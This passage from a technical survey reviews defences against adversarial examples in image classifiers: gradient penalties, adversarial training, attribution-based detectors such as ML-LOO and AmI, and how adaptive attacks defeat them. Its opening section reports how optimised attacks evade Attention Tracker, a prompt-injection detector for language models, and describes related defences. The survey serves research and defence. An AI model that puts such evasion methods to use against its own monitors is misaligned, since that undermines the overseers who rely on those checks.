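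*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a stricter way to count false alarms for such a detector. Google's researchers used the highest false-alarm rate on any single harmless document rather than the average, which can be low even when the detector has a serious problem with one kind of content. They also tested with automated attacks and conversations of several turns.

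Adaptive attacks are a more serious problem for Attention Tracker than long documents. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, optimising attacks to evade the detector raised the share it missed from zero to 66% on one benchmark and from 69% to 100% on the other. Attention is a weak basis for security if an attacker can change it without losing control of the output. Another defence, *BASIS* (2026), uses a probe trained on attention, and its tests include attacks optimised to lower the probe's score. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses attention after an attack to trace the output back to the text that caused it, and its tests include attacks designed to draw the model's attention away from that text.

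## Training against adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, and the effects add up, so it doesn't need a shortcut in any particular region. The input gradient, the simplest attribution map, can be used to estimate how much such a change can affect the model's output. Researchers have therefore tried to make models robust by controlling the gradient during training.

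### How far a small change can raise the loss

Let $\ell(x)$ be the classification loss on image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}$$

If no input value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker raises this sum most by moving every value the full distance in the direction of its derivative's sign. The loss then rises by about

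$$\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right| = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_1$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an attack that takes exactly this one step.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) measured the sum of absolute input gradients on 10,000 ImageNet images. For Swin-B, an image transformer, the sum averaged 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images.

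Predicting the rise in loss from these figures requires a perturbation limit in the same units as the network's inputs. The usual ImageNet limit of $4/255$, or 0.0157, applies to pixel values between 0 and 1. Preprocessing subtracts an average from each value and divides the result by a standard deviation of about 0.225, so the limit on the network's inputs is $0.0157/0.225 \approx 0.07$. The predicted rise is then about 271 for the standard network and 2.6 for the adversarially trained one. For comparison, guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a loss of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$.

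The standard network's gradient is large in total because an image has so many input values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 of them, so the average gradient is only 0.026 per value.

The estimate agrees with the results of real attacks. AutoAttack fooled the standard network on every image, while the adversarially trained network classified 56.2% correctly. Within the robust network, the gradient sum averaged 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 on images where it succeeded. These sums correspond to predicted rises of 0.8 and 5.3.

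### Where the linear estimate breaks down

The prediction of 271 shouldn't be taken literally, because the standard network's gradient changes completely over distances much smaller than the limit. The estimate can also be too low. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved gradually from clean images to attacked ones, the gradients of their robust networks grew, so the loss rose faster than the gradient at the clean image would suggest.

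A gradient can even be close to zero at an image and large at nearby inputs. A standard ResNet-50 withstood the ten-step attack on 0.25% of the images, where its gradient sum averaged just 0.03. AutoAttack then fooled it on all of these images. The ten-step attack probably failed because the gradients were too small to guide it. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made many weak defences look strong.

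Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a condition that includes the error of the linear estimate. Let $m(x)$ be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so that $m$ is negative when the network is right. Let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the most by which $m$ can exceed its linear estimate, for any image and any perturbation within the limit. No permitted perturbation can change a correct answer if

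$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon) < -m(x)$$

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.6, the gradient sum is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03. The linear part is then 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. An error of 0.2 brings the total to 0.5, which is less than the lead, so the image is safe. An error of 0.4 brings it to 0.7, and there is no guarantee. Small gradients are therefore not enough without a large lead and a gradient that stays steady nearby. Dividing all the network's scores by ten would not make the image safer, because it would cut the lead to 0.06 as well as the gradient sum to 1.

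Nobody can compute $\omega$ exactly for a large network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. The bounds based on these estimates sometimes failed. For one network, the bound implied an error rate of at most 55.3% under attack, but their attacks raised it to 58.7%.

### Early gradient penalties

Ross and Doshi-Velez, two of the three researchers behind *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed in 2018 to defend networks by penalising the squared input gradient. This resembles their earlier penalty with a mask over the whole image. Several other groups tried similar penalties, but according to Finlay and Oberman, none had matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks. That method solves

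$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ are the network's weights. For every batch, it first searches for the most harmful perturbation by projected gradient descent (PGD), then trains the network to classify the perturbed images correctly. Heo and colleagues' perturbation training on skin images is a variant of this method.

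A gradient penalty avoids the search but normally requires the gradient of a gradient. Finlay and Oberman replaced this with a comparison of two loss values. If $d$ is the direction of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is a small step, then

$$\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

Because the right-hand side uses a point a short distance from the image, it also discourages sudden changes in the gradient. For attacks with a per-pixel limit, they used a similar formula for the squared sum of absolute gradients. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent.

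| Training | Clean images | Attack, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.6 | 29.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, limit 2/255 | 93.8 | 83.2 | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, limit 8/255 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 54.0 | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 93.6 | 75.1 | 29.6 | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0 | 81.5 | 41.3 | 5.2 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as about five points more robust than a gradient penalty, but the gap between the best networks is 1.7 points at the smaller perturbation limit and 12.7 at the larger one. However, the network that did best at the larger limit was 7.3 points less accurate on clean images than the one with the stronger gradient penalty.

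They attacked 1,000 images with four methods and counted the best result for each image. One of the methods uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gains. On ImageNet, where they didn't adversarially train a network for comparison, the penalty was much less effective. With the stronger penalty, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 89.7% of clean images, 47.2% of images attacked at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255.

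### A gradient penalty that works on ImageNet

In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues brought the method close to adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a Swin-B, which had already learned ImageNet in the ordinary way, to minimise

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1$$

with $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $\sigma = 0.225$. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the loss under the worst perturbation. The network saw no perturbed images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with AutoAttack at three limits.

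| Training | Clean images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Adversarial training used only the 4/255 limit, so the narrow gaps between the two methods at smaller limits may make the penalty look better than it is.

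The remaining gap at 4/255 probably comes from behaviour away from the training images. The two robust networks had almost the same gradients and curvature on clean images, but along the direction of an attack, gradients grew faster in the network trained with the penalty. Ghitu and colleagues call this weakness fragility. Penalising gradients at perturbed images may help. An adversarially trained network given one further pass through the data with this penalty reached 56.5% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% without it.

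These results come from tests with strong attacks. AutoAttack includes one method that uses no gradients and others that don't use the penalised loss. Doubling the number of steps in most of its attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 percentage points, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08. Perturbations made for the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than those made for the penalised network itself. With gradient masking, perturbations made for another network often work better.

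### Why the activation function matters

Earlier gradient penalties may have failed on large datasets partly because of the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. Many image networks use ReLU, which returns $\max(0,z)$ and has a sharp corner at zero. Swin transformers use GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by replacing the activation functions in a ResNet-50.

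| Training | Activation | Clean images (%) | AutoAttack, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Gradient penalty | SiLU (also smooth) | 61.8 | 30.6 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial | GELU | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| Adversarial | SiLU | 60.6 | 33.4 |

The smoothness of the activation function hardly matters for adversarial training but is decisive for the gradient penalty. For example, a neuron with output $\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ has input gradient $w$ when $wx+b$ is positive and zero when it is negative. Lowering $b$ far enough would make the gradient zero, but a small change in $b$ does not affect it, so the penalty gives training no signal to lower $b$. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes gradually with $b$, so training can adjust $b$ to reduce the penalty.

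This may also explain why Finlay and Oberman had some success with ReLU networks. Their formula compares loss values at two points, so training doesn't need to differentiate the gradient. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the penalty also needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a low learning rate at the start. Without these, performance fell sharply even in networks with smooth activation functions.

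### Gradients that look like the image

The gradients of a robust network trace the outlines of the object, and researchers call them perceptually aligned. Those of a standard network look like noise. Across 10,000 images, the correlation between the log of gradient size and the log of edge strength was about −0.45 for a standard Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust ones.

To test whether sensible-looking gradients make a network robust, Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained a network so that its class gradients resembled typical images of each class. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but helped only slightly on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

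Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used edges as the target instead. Their loss rewards a high cosine similarity between the gradient of a class score and a map $E(x)$ of the image's edges:

$$E(x) = |g_u * x|^2 + |g_v * x|^2$$

Here $g_u$ and $g_v$ are filters that measure horizontal and vertical changes in brightness, and $*$ applies a filter to the image. The resulting network had 76.8% accuracy on clean images and 35.0% under AutoAttack. The latter is more than 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training.

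They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is striking because cosine similarity constrains only the direction of the gradient, not its size. By the first-order estimate, a network with gradient sums in the thousands could hardly resist attacks at this limit. Training on edges therefore probably also made the gradients smaller or steadier, and that may be what caused the robustness.

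A failed variant supports this reading. When the researchers compared the edges with the *absolute* value of the gradient, which saliency maps usually show, the trained network's map matched the edges, but the network wasn't robust. Training had made the gradient's sign flip rapidly from pixel to pixel, which can't be seen in a map of absolute values.

The adversarially trained network also had unusually small gradients in the green colour channel. Copying this feature by doubling the gradient penalty on green didn't help either. Clean accuracy fell from 77.7% to 77.4% and robust accuracy from 51.7% to 51.4%.

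### Maps that stay the same under attack

An attacker can also leave the prediction alone and change the attribution map. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trained networks to resist this. For an image $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$, integrated gradients divides the change in loss among the pixels. If $\mathrm{IG}(x,x')$ is the list of these contributions, training minimises

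$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'}\, s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)$$

where $s$ measures how large the contributions are.

This formula connects stable maps with the other defences. Integrated gradients add up to the total change, $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$. If $s$ sums the contributions and $\lambda = 1$, the objective becomes $\max_{x'}\ell(x')$, which is adversarial training. If $s$ sums their absolute values and the gradient at $x$ is used in place of the gradients along the path, the second term becomes a gradient penalty. Adversarial training controls the map only weakly because contributions of opposite sign cancel. For example, +5 and −5 sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 10. In a single-layer network, both choices of $s$ lead to the same training objective.

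Chen, Wu and colleagues report that their networks had more stable attribution maps than adversarially trained ones and resisted ordinary attacks about as well. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019) later got less favourable results for this approach in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, which compared it with adversarial training and with their own method, ART. ART trains a network so that the gradient of the correct class resembles the image, using inputs perturbed to make this hard.

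In the table, map overlap is the share of the most highlighted pixels that are still among the most highlighted after an attack on the map. The last column is accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack on the prediction. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Training | Map overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain | 40.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 69.0 | 87.3 | 44.1 |
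| CIFAR-10 | ART | 92.9 | 89.8 | 37.6 |
| House numbers | Plain | 60.4 | 95.7 | 0.0 |
| House numbers | Adversarial | 39.7 | 92.8 | 50.1 |
| House numbers | ART | 61.4 | 95.5 | 43.6 |
| Flowers | Plain | 38.2 | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Flowers | Robust attribution, best version | 66.3 | 82.4 | 47.1 |
| Flowers | Adversarial | 80.8 | 92.6 | 69.9 |
| Flowers | ART | 79.8 | 93.2 | 33.1 |

The stability of a network's attribution maps does not reliably indicate how robust its predictions are. On house numbers, adversarial training made the maps less stable than plain training did, yet the network withstood half of the attacks. On flowers, ART's maps were about as stable as those of the adversarially trained network, but the ART network was less than half as accurate under attack. On traffic signs, the best version of robust attribution regularisation was 77.1% accurate under attack, compared with 87.5%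 for adversarial training. AutoAttack might have found more errors, so all of these figures for accuracy under attack are upper bounds.

In theory, a sufficiently stable map does guarantee a stable prediction. Singh and colleagues show that if the scores in a map $A$ add up to the output $f$, then

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le \|A(x)-A(x')\|_1$$

But this concerns the size of the scores, and map overlap depends only on their ranking. If an attack cut every score to a third of its value, the overlap would still be perfect, even though the output would have fallen by two-thirds.

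In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) measured how far an attack could change the direction of a gradient map, on a scale from 0 to about 2. In an extreme case, replacing the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones lowered this measure to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes. Their own method, training with a high learning rate, lowered the measure from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised accuracy from 77% to 83% without extra computation. They didn't test whether the resulting model's predictions resist attacks.

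### Explanation-guided adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't specify which part of the image a network should use, and explanation-guided training usually ignores attacks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combined the two in a method called EGAT. Its loss has four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{attack}} + L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{mix}}$$

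$L_{\text{attack}}$ penalises changes in the prediction and in the Grad-CAM map when PGD perturbs the image. $L_{\text{map}}$ moves the map closer to a guide map. $L_{\text{mix}}$ trains the model to give correct answers and consistent maps on blends of two images from the same class, and keeps the maps sparse.

The guide map is a greyscale copy of the photograph, so the method needs no masks. But the map has the same flaw as Hong and colleagues' brightness masks, because bright areas are not necessarily relevant.

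EGAT averaged 62.8% accuracy on VLCS and 50.1% on Terra Incognita under a ten-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 0.02, or about 5/255. Plain training averaged 15.7% and 10.5%, and the best of six earlier methods reached 25.9% and 21.7%. None of the six was standard adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of EGAT's gain comes from the maps.

In the paper's ablation, removing the guide map slightly raised accuracy under attack, to 64.0% on VLCS and 52.3% on Terra Incognita. Removing the term for attacks lowered it to 21.5% on Terra Incognita. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on attacked images. The network without the guide map was still penalized for changes in its Grad-CAM map, so the effect of that penalty remains unknown.

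Chen, Chen and colleagues accept adversarial training alone may be enough for users who don't need explanations, but say the guide map improves the explanations. The evidence for this is mixed. Comprehensiveness, which measures whether deleting the highlighted parts destroys the prediction, improved on four of the eight sub-datasets, and sufficiency on only two.

The attacks were also fairly weak. They included FGSM, a version of it with momentum, ten-step PGD and an attack based on image generation, but not AutoAttack or an attack designed to defeat EGAT. With larger perturbation limits, accuracy under PGD on Terra Incognita dropped to between 10% and 20%.

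### EGAT under distribution shift

Chen, Chen and colleagues also argue that stable explanations help when the background changes. They assume that an image divides cleanly into object and background pixels and that the label depends only on the object. If only the background changes, by an amount of size $\Delta$, they show that the output changes by at most

$$\kappa_{\text{bg}}\,\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa_\Phi\,\Delta^2$$

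where $\kappa_{\text{bg}}$ is the largest gradient on the background and $\kappa_\Phi$ limits how quickly the gradient changes. They conclude that EGAT is provably more stable than adversarial training because it makes both constants smaller. The bound is sound, but they don't prove that EGAT lowers the constants, and a greyscale guide map gives it no reliable way to recognise the background.

The squared term also makes the bound weak for real shifts. With both constants at 0.01, a change of size 0.1 can move the output by up to about 0.001. A change of size 10 can move it by up to 0.6, and the squared term accounts for 0.5 of that.

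The researchers trained networks on one VLCS collection and tested them on another, in all 12 combinations. EGAT averaged 65.9%, compared with 61.5% for plain training and 63.6% for a simple gradient penalty. It ranked first in four of the tests and never below third. Some of these rankings are doubtful because, for two of the competing methods, three pairs of results are identical to two decimal places when the training and test collections are swapped. For example, one method scores 34.75% when trained on Caltech101 and tested on SUN09, and the same the other way round. This looks like a copying error.

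Chen, Chen and colleagues give two likely reasons why EGAT did worse in those cases. Maps of cluttered scenes can be noisy, and the noise may strengthen a shortcut instead of weakening it. And if the useful features of a class differ from place to place, a penalty for changing the map can make the network rely on features that don't transfer.

With better guide maps, made by people, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007 and from 39.0% to 45.4% on SUN09. The content of the guide map therefore seems to matter for distribution shift, although it made little difference to robustness against attacks.

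### Refinement guided by LIME

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution to select which gradients to penalise. The method flags an input feature as spurious if LIME gives it a high score that a reference network doesn't support, if its gradient is large, or if its LIME score varies a lot when the input changes slightly. It then masks the flagged features, penalises their gradients and trains the network on FGSM examples, repeating the cycle until the results settle.

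On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.01 (about 2.6/255), accuracy under PGD rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. But the baseline had no adversarial training, and the paper gives no results for a network trained on the FGSM examples without LIME, so the gain may have little to do with attribution.

A known risk of training on FGSM examples is that the model learns to resist only FGSM. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that this eventually happened to a Swin-B, which at one point scored 52% against FGSM but 9.8% against a 100-step PGD attack.

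The refined network shows signs of the same problem on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. On foggy images, its accuracy under FGSM stayed between 57% and 58% as the limit rose from 0.01 to 0.03, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 2.0%. For most other corruptions, the network still scored between 53% and 72% under PGD at the highest limit. The paper doesn't state the number of PGD steps and doesn't use AutoAttack, so the network's true robustness could be considerably lower.

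The method's theory also has a gap. It calculates a minimum size for a successful perturbation from the gradient of the correct class, but leaves the flagged features out of that gradient because their individual gradients are small. An attacker can still change those features, and many small gradients can add up to a serious weakness, as with the standard Swin-B. If 3,000 of the 3,072 input values in a CIFAR image had gradients of only 0.01, they would add 30 to the gradient sum.

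### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

Making a model resistant to small perturbations can make it less robust to distribution shift. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi argued in 2022 that adversarial training can make a model rely more on spurious features. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes that result and studies when it holds.

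They consider a linear classifier with one core feature and one spurious feature. Each feature has an average of $+\mu$ or $-\mu$, with random noise around it. The core feature always matches the label, and the spurious one matches it with probability $\zeta$. A larger $\mu$ makes a feature easier to learn. To simplify the mathematics, they train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They then compare the two classifiers on test data where the spurious feature is random.

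With a per-feature limit, the attack moves both features by the same amount $\varepsilon$ against the label. In a rough calculation, the core feature points towards the label with average strength $\mu_1$ and the spurious one with average strength $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$. Subtracting $\varepsilon$ from both removes a larger share of the weaker signal. The table uses an exaggerated $\varepsilon$ of 0.5.

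| $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (spurious) | $\zeta$ | Core and spurious strength, before | After | Core divided by spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 1.3 → 1.7 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 and 1.8 | 0.5 and 1.3 | 0.6 → 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.0 and 0.9 | 1.5 and 0.4 | 2.2 → 3.8 |

This matches the pattern in Wang, Pan and Wang's full analysis. When the shortcut is only moderately reliable, the perturbations can push the classifier towards the core feature, even if the shortcut is easier to learn. When the shortcut is both very reliable and easier to learn, the perturbations make the classifier rely on it more. If the core feature is easier to learn, they can help even when the shortcut is very reliable. An attack that limits the overall length of the perturbation, instead of the change to each feature, gave no consistent benefit.

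Ordinary adversarial training, which perturbs the data at every step, produced similar results in their experiments. All of the experiments used linear classifiers and artificial data with two features, because it is hard to measure or adjust how learnable a feature is in real photographs. However, the damaging case is realistic, since the background in Waterbirds-95 is a very reliable shortcut that networks evidently learn easily. Anyone who trains a network against small perturbations should therefore measure its worst-group accuracy as well as its robust accuracy.

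## Flagging adversarial and unfamiliar inputs by their attribution maps

Even adversarially trained models misclassify many attacked images. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate program to reject suspicious inputs, as some defences do with prompts for language models. An adversarial image that looks normal to a person may still have an unusual attribution map. Unfamiliar inputs may also have unusual maps. A classifier trained only on animals has to name an animal even when shown a photograph of a sofa, and the sofa's map may look unlike the maps of real animals.

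To turn this idea into a detector, somebody has to define "unusual" as a number and choose a threshold.

### The spread of leave-one-out scores

In Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, the starting point is leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that sets one input value at a time to zero. If $f_c(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class and $x_{(i)}$ is the image without value $i$, the score is

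$$\phi_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{(i)})$$

These scores were more spread out for adversarial images than for natural ones. The detector flags an image if the interquartile range of its scores, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, exceeds a threshold.

Yang and colleagues suspect that attacks move images into regions where the model is unstable. For example, suppose the probability is the logistic function $\sigma(s)$ and removing one pixel lowers $s$ by 0.2. For a natural image with $s = 6$, the probability falls by 0.0005. For an adversarial image just past the decision boundary, with $s = 0.2$, it falls by 0.05, about 90 times as much. But in this example the spread of the attributions gives no information beyond the model's confidence, which is also low near the boundary.

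An attacker can therefore evade the simple detector by altering the image further until the model is confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues found that the detector did poorly on such images, but neurons in the middle layers still showed signs of uncertainty. Their full method, ML-LOO, computes the interquartile range of leave-one-out scores for many neurons as well as the output. A logistic regression then combines these ranges into one score. The regression needs examples of attacks to learn from, and they trained it on 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 natural images from which those were made.

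The table shows the share of adversarial images that ML-LOO detected at three false-alarm rates. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model misclassify it.

| Data and network | Attack | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Carlini–Wagner | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | PGD | 96% | 98% | 98% |
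| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | Carlini–Wagner | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Carlini–Wagner | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | Carlini–Wagner | 7% | 66% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | PGD | 21% | 75% | 96% |

ML-LOO usually beat three detectors that don't use attribution. At a 10% false-alarm rate it looks reliable on all four of these networks, but at 1% it missed most of the attacks on three of them. It is also slow, because leave-one-out runs the model once for each input value, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 of them.

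The experiments covered known attacks, attacks with mixed confidence levels and attacks missing from the detector's training data. None was designed to keep the spread small.

### Masking the most important pixels

*Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha et al., 2019) proposes a detector that needs no training. It ranks pixels by integrated gradients, computed with a black baseline, and blackens the highest-ranked ones a few at a time. If the predicted label changes early, the detector flags the image. The reasoning is that a wrong prediction depends on a few pixels with high attribution, while a correct one is supported by the whole object.

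The table shows how often the label changed. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a nearby point across the decision boundary. An adversarial patch is a visible sticker that makes the model make a mistake. The last row counts only images where the patch had worked.

| Images | Digits, top 20% masked | ImageNet, top 0.4% masked |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19% | 33% |
| FGSM | 72% | 71–76% |
| PGD | 68% | 71% |
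| DeepFool | 67% | 95% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 53% | 97% |
| Adversarial patches | – | 98–99.7% |

The method works best on patches, where nearly all the high-ranked pixels lie on the sticker. But masking also changed the label of a third of the clean ImageNet photographs, although Jha and colleagues describe clean images as robust to it. Even with only 0.1% of the pixels masked, 18% changed label. Few applications could accept so many false alarms.

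They also give a theorem that would save time. If masking some of the top pixels changes the label, then masking all of them changes it too, so the detector only has to test the largest mask. The theorem assumes that removing pixels with positive scores can only weaken the prediction, which is not true of networks in general. Take a model that answers "yes" when

$$0.6 + 0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2 - (x_1-x_2)^2$$

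is positive. At $(1, 1)$ the value is 0.8, and integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 0.1. Masking one feature lowers the value to −0.3 and changes the answer, but masking both raises it to 0.6 and changes the answer back. It is safer to mask the pixels gradually, as their published algorithm does.

### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduces AmI, a defence for face recognition. AmI links parts of the face to neurons inside the network rather than computing a map of the input. It is based on the principle that a sound identification should rest on features people can recognise.

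To find the neurons for the nose, the researchers pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose into other people's faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. They called a neuron a "witness" for the nose if it passed both tests in a majority vote over ten photographs. They did the same for the mouth and each eye. Each part had fewer than 20 witnesses per layer, in layers of 64 to 4,096 neurons.

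AmI then makes a second copy of the network. If $v$ is the value of a witness and $z$ is its distance above the minimum in standard deviations, the copy replaces $v$ with

$$v' = \big(2.15 - e^{-z/\beta}\big)\,v$$

where $\beta$ is a setting with a default of 60. The copy weakens other neurons whose values are above the witnesses' average. AmI flags a photograph if the two networks name different people.

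Tao and colleagues tested seven attacks with 100 adversarial images each and reported an average detection rate of 94%, with false alarms on 9.9% of ordinary photographs. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that checks whether smoothing an image and reducing its range of colours changes the prediction, detected 55% of the adversarial images and raised false alarms on 23.3% of the ordinary ones.

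Their ablations suggest that weakening the other neurons, rather than strengthening the witnesses, exposed the attacks. In two patch tests, weakening alone caught 94% and 97% of the images, while strengthening alone caught only 8% and 19%. Leaving out the nose witnesses hardly changed detection but raised false alarms to 27.4%. The witnesses may mainly keep the second network accurate on ordinary faces while the weakening disturbs the attack.

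### How AmI failed

Nicholas Carlini, who co-designed the Carlini–Wagner attack, soon tested AmI in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (2019). He produced images that fooled the original network with high confidence, without using any information about the defence. If AmI flagged an image, he made another with a different wrong identity as the target, and repeated this until one went undetected. This always worked, with a median of 25 attempts, even though AmI was sensitive enough to wrongly flag 9.9% of ordinary images. He changed each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual limit.

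These results are compatible with a high detection rate for single attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of passing, a median of 25 would mean that AmI rejected about 97% of them. But an attacker with a copy of both networks can discard the failures in private and submit only the image that passes. The 94% figure was measured on images made without regard to the detector, so it is weak evidence of how well AmI would detect the images an attacker would choose to send.

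In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) then tried to reproduce the original detection rates. They got much lower rates with the default $\beta$, and could match the published figures only by choosing a different $\beta$ for most of the attacks. In the table, "first" and "next" are two ways of choosing the wrong identity, and the iterative attack repeats FGSM in small steps.

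| Attack | Reported in 2018 | Default $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Iterative | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender can't choose $\beta$ this way, because they don't know the attack in advance. Detection also varied with the operating system and the software framework, although these comparisons used only a few images.

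Ma and colleagues found that AmI with $\beta = 5$ caught every image that had evaded it at the default $\beta = 60$. They conclude that AmI can still work against Carlini's attack, and criticise Carlini for counting only missed attacks. However, the images had been selected to evade AmI at $\beta = 60$. An attacker facing $\beta = 5$ would select images that evade it at that setting, and neither Ma and colleagues nor Carlini tested this.

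A lower $\beta$ also makes AmI flag more inputs of every kind. For a witness with $z = 3$, the multiplier is 1.20 at the default and 1.60 at $\beta = 5$, so the two networks disagree more often whatever the input. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), AmI with $\beta = 5$ caught all 1,320 attacked images that had fooled the original network, but only by flagging nearly everything, including 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 that hadn't fooled it. With the default, it caught 10 of 13 and flagged only 10 of 4,251. The comparison is rough because the two series evidently contain different images. Far more images fooled the original network in the $\beta = 5$ series, and $\beta$ can't explain that because it doesn't affect that network.

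In their 2025 paper, Ma and Ye call for evaluations that count both missed attacks and false alarms, and that check whether a detector works in different software environments. They don't propose a repair, although the paper's title suggests one.

### Attacks that target the detector

A detector gives an attacker a second condition to meet. If $D$ is the detector's score, $\tau$ its threshold and $y$ the correct label, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

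$$f(x+\delta) \ne y,\qquad D(x+\delta) \le \tau,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

An evaluation that uses only the first and last conditions measures how often the detector happens to flag ordinary attacks. An adaptive evaluation searches for inputs that meet all three conditions. Carlini did a very crude version of this search by trial and error, and he expects an attack designed for AmI to be much more efficient.

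Attribution maps are a particularly weak basis for a detector because they are easy to change. Sarpong and Commey explain why for ReLU networks, whose output consists of flat pieces joined at edges. The gradient is constant on each piece and jumps at the edges. For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can compute $f(x) = |x|$. Its output is 0.001 at both $x = -0.001$ and $x = 0.001$, but its gradient is −1 at the first point and +1 at the second. A network with thousands of inputs has many such edges near any image, so an attacker has many ways to change the map while keeping the prediction.

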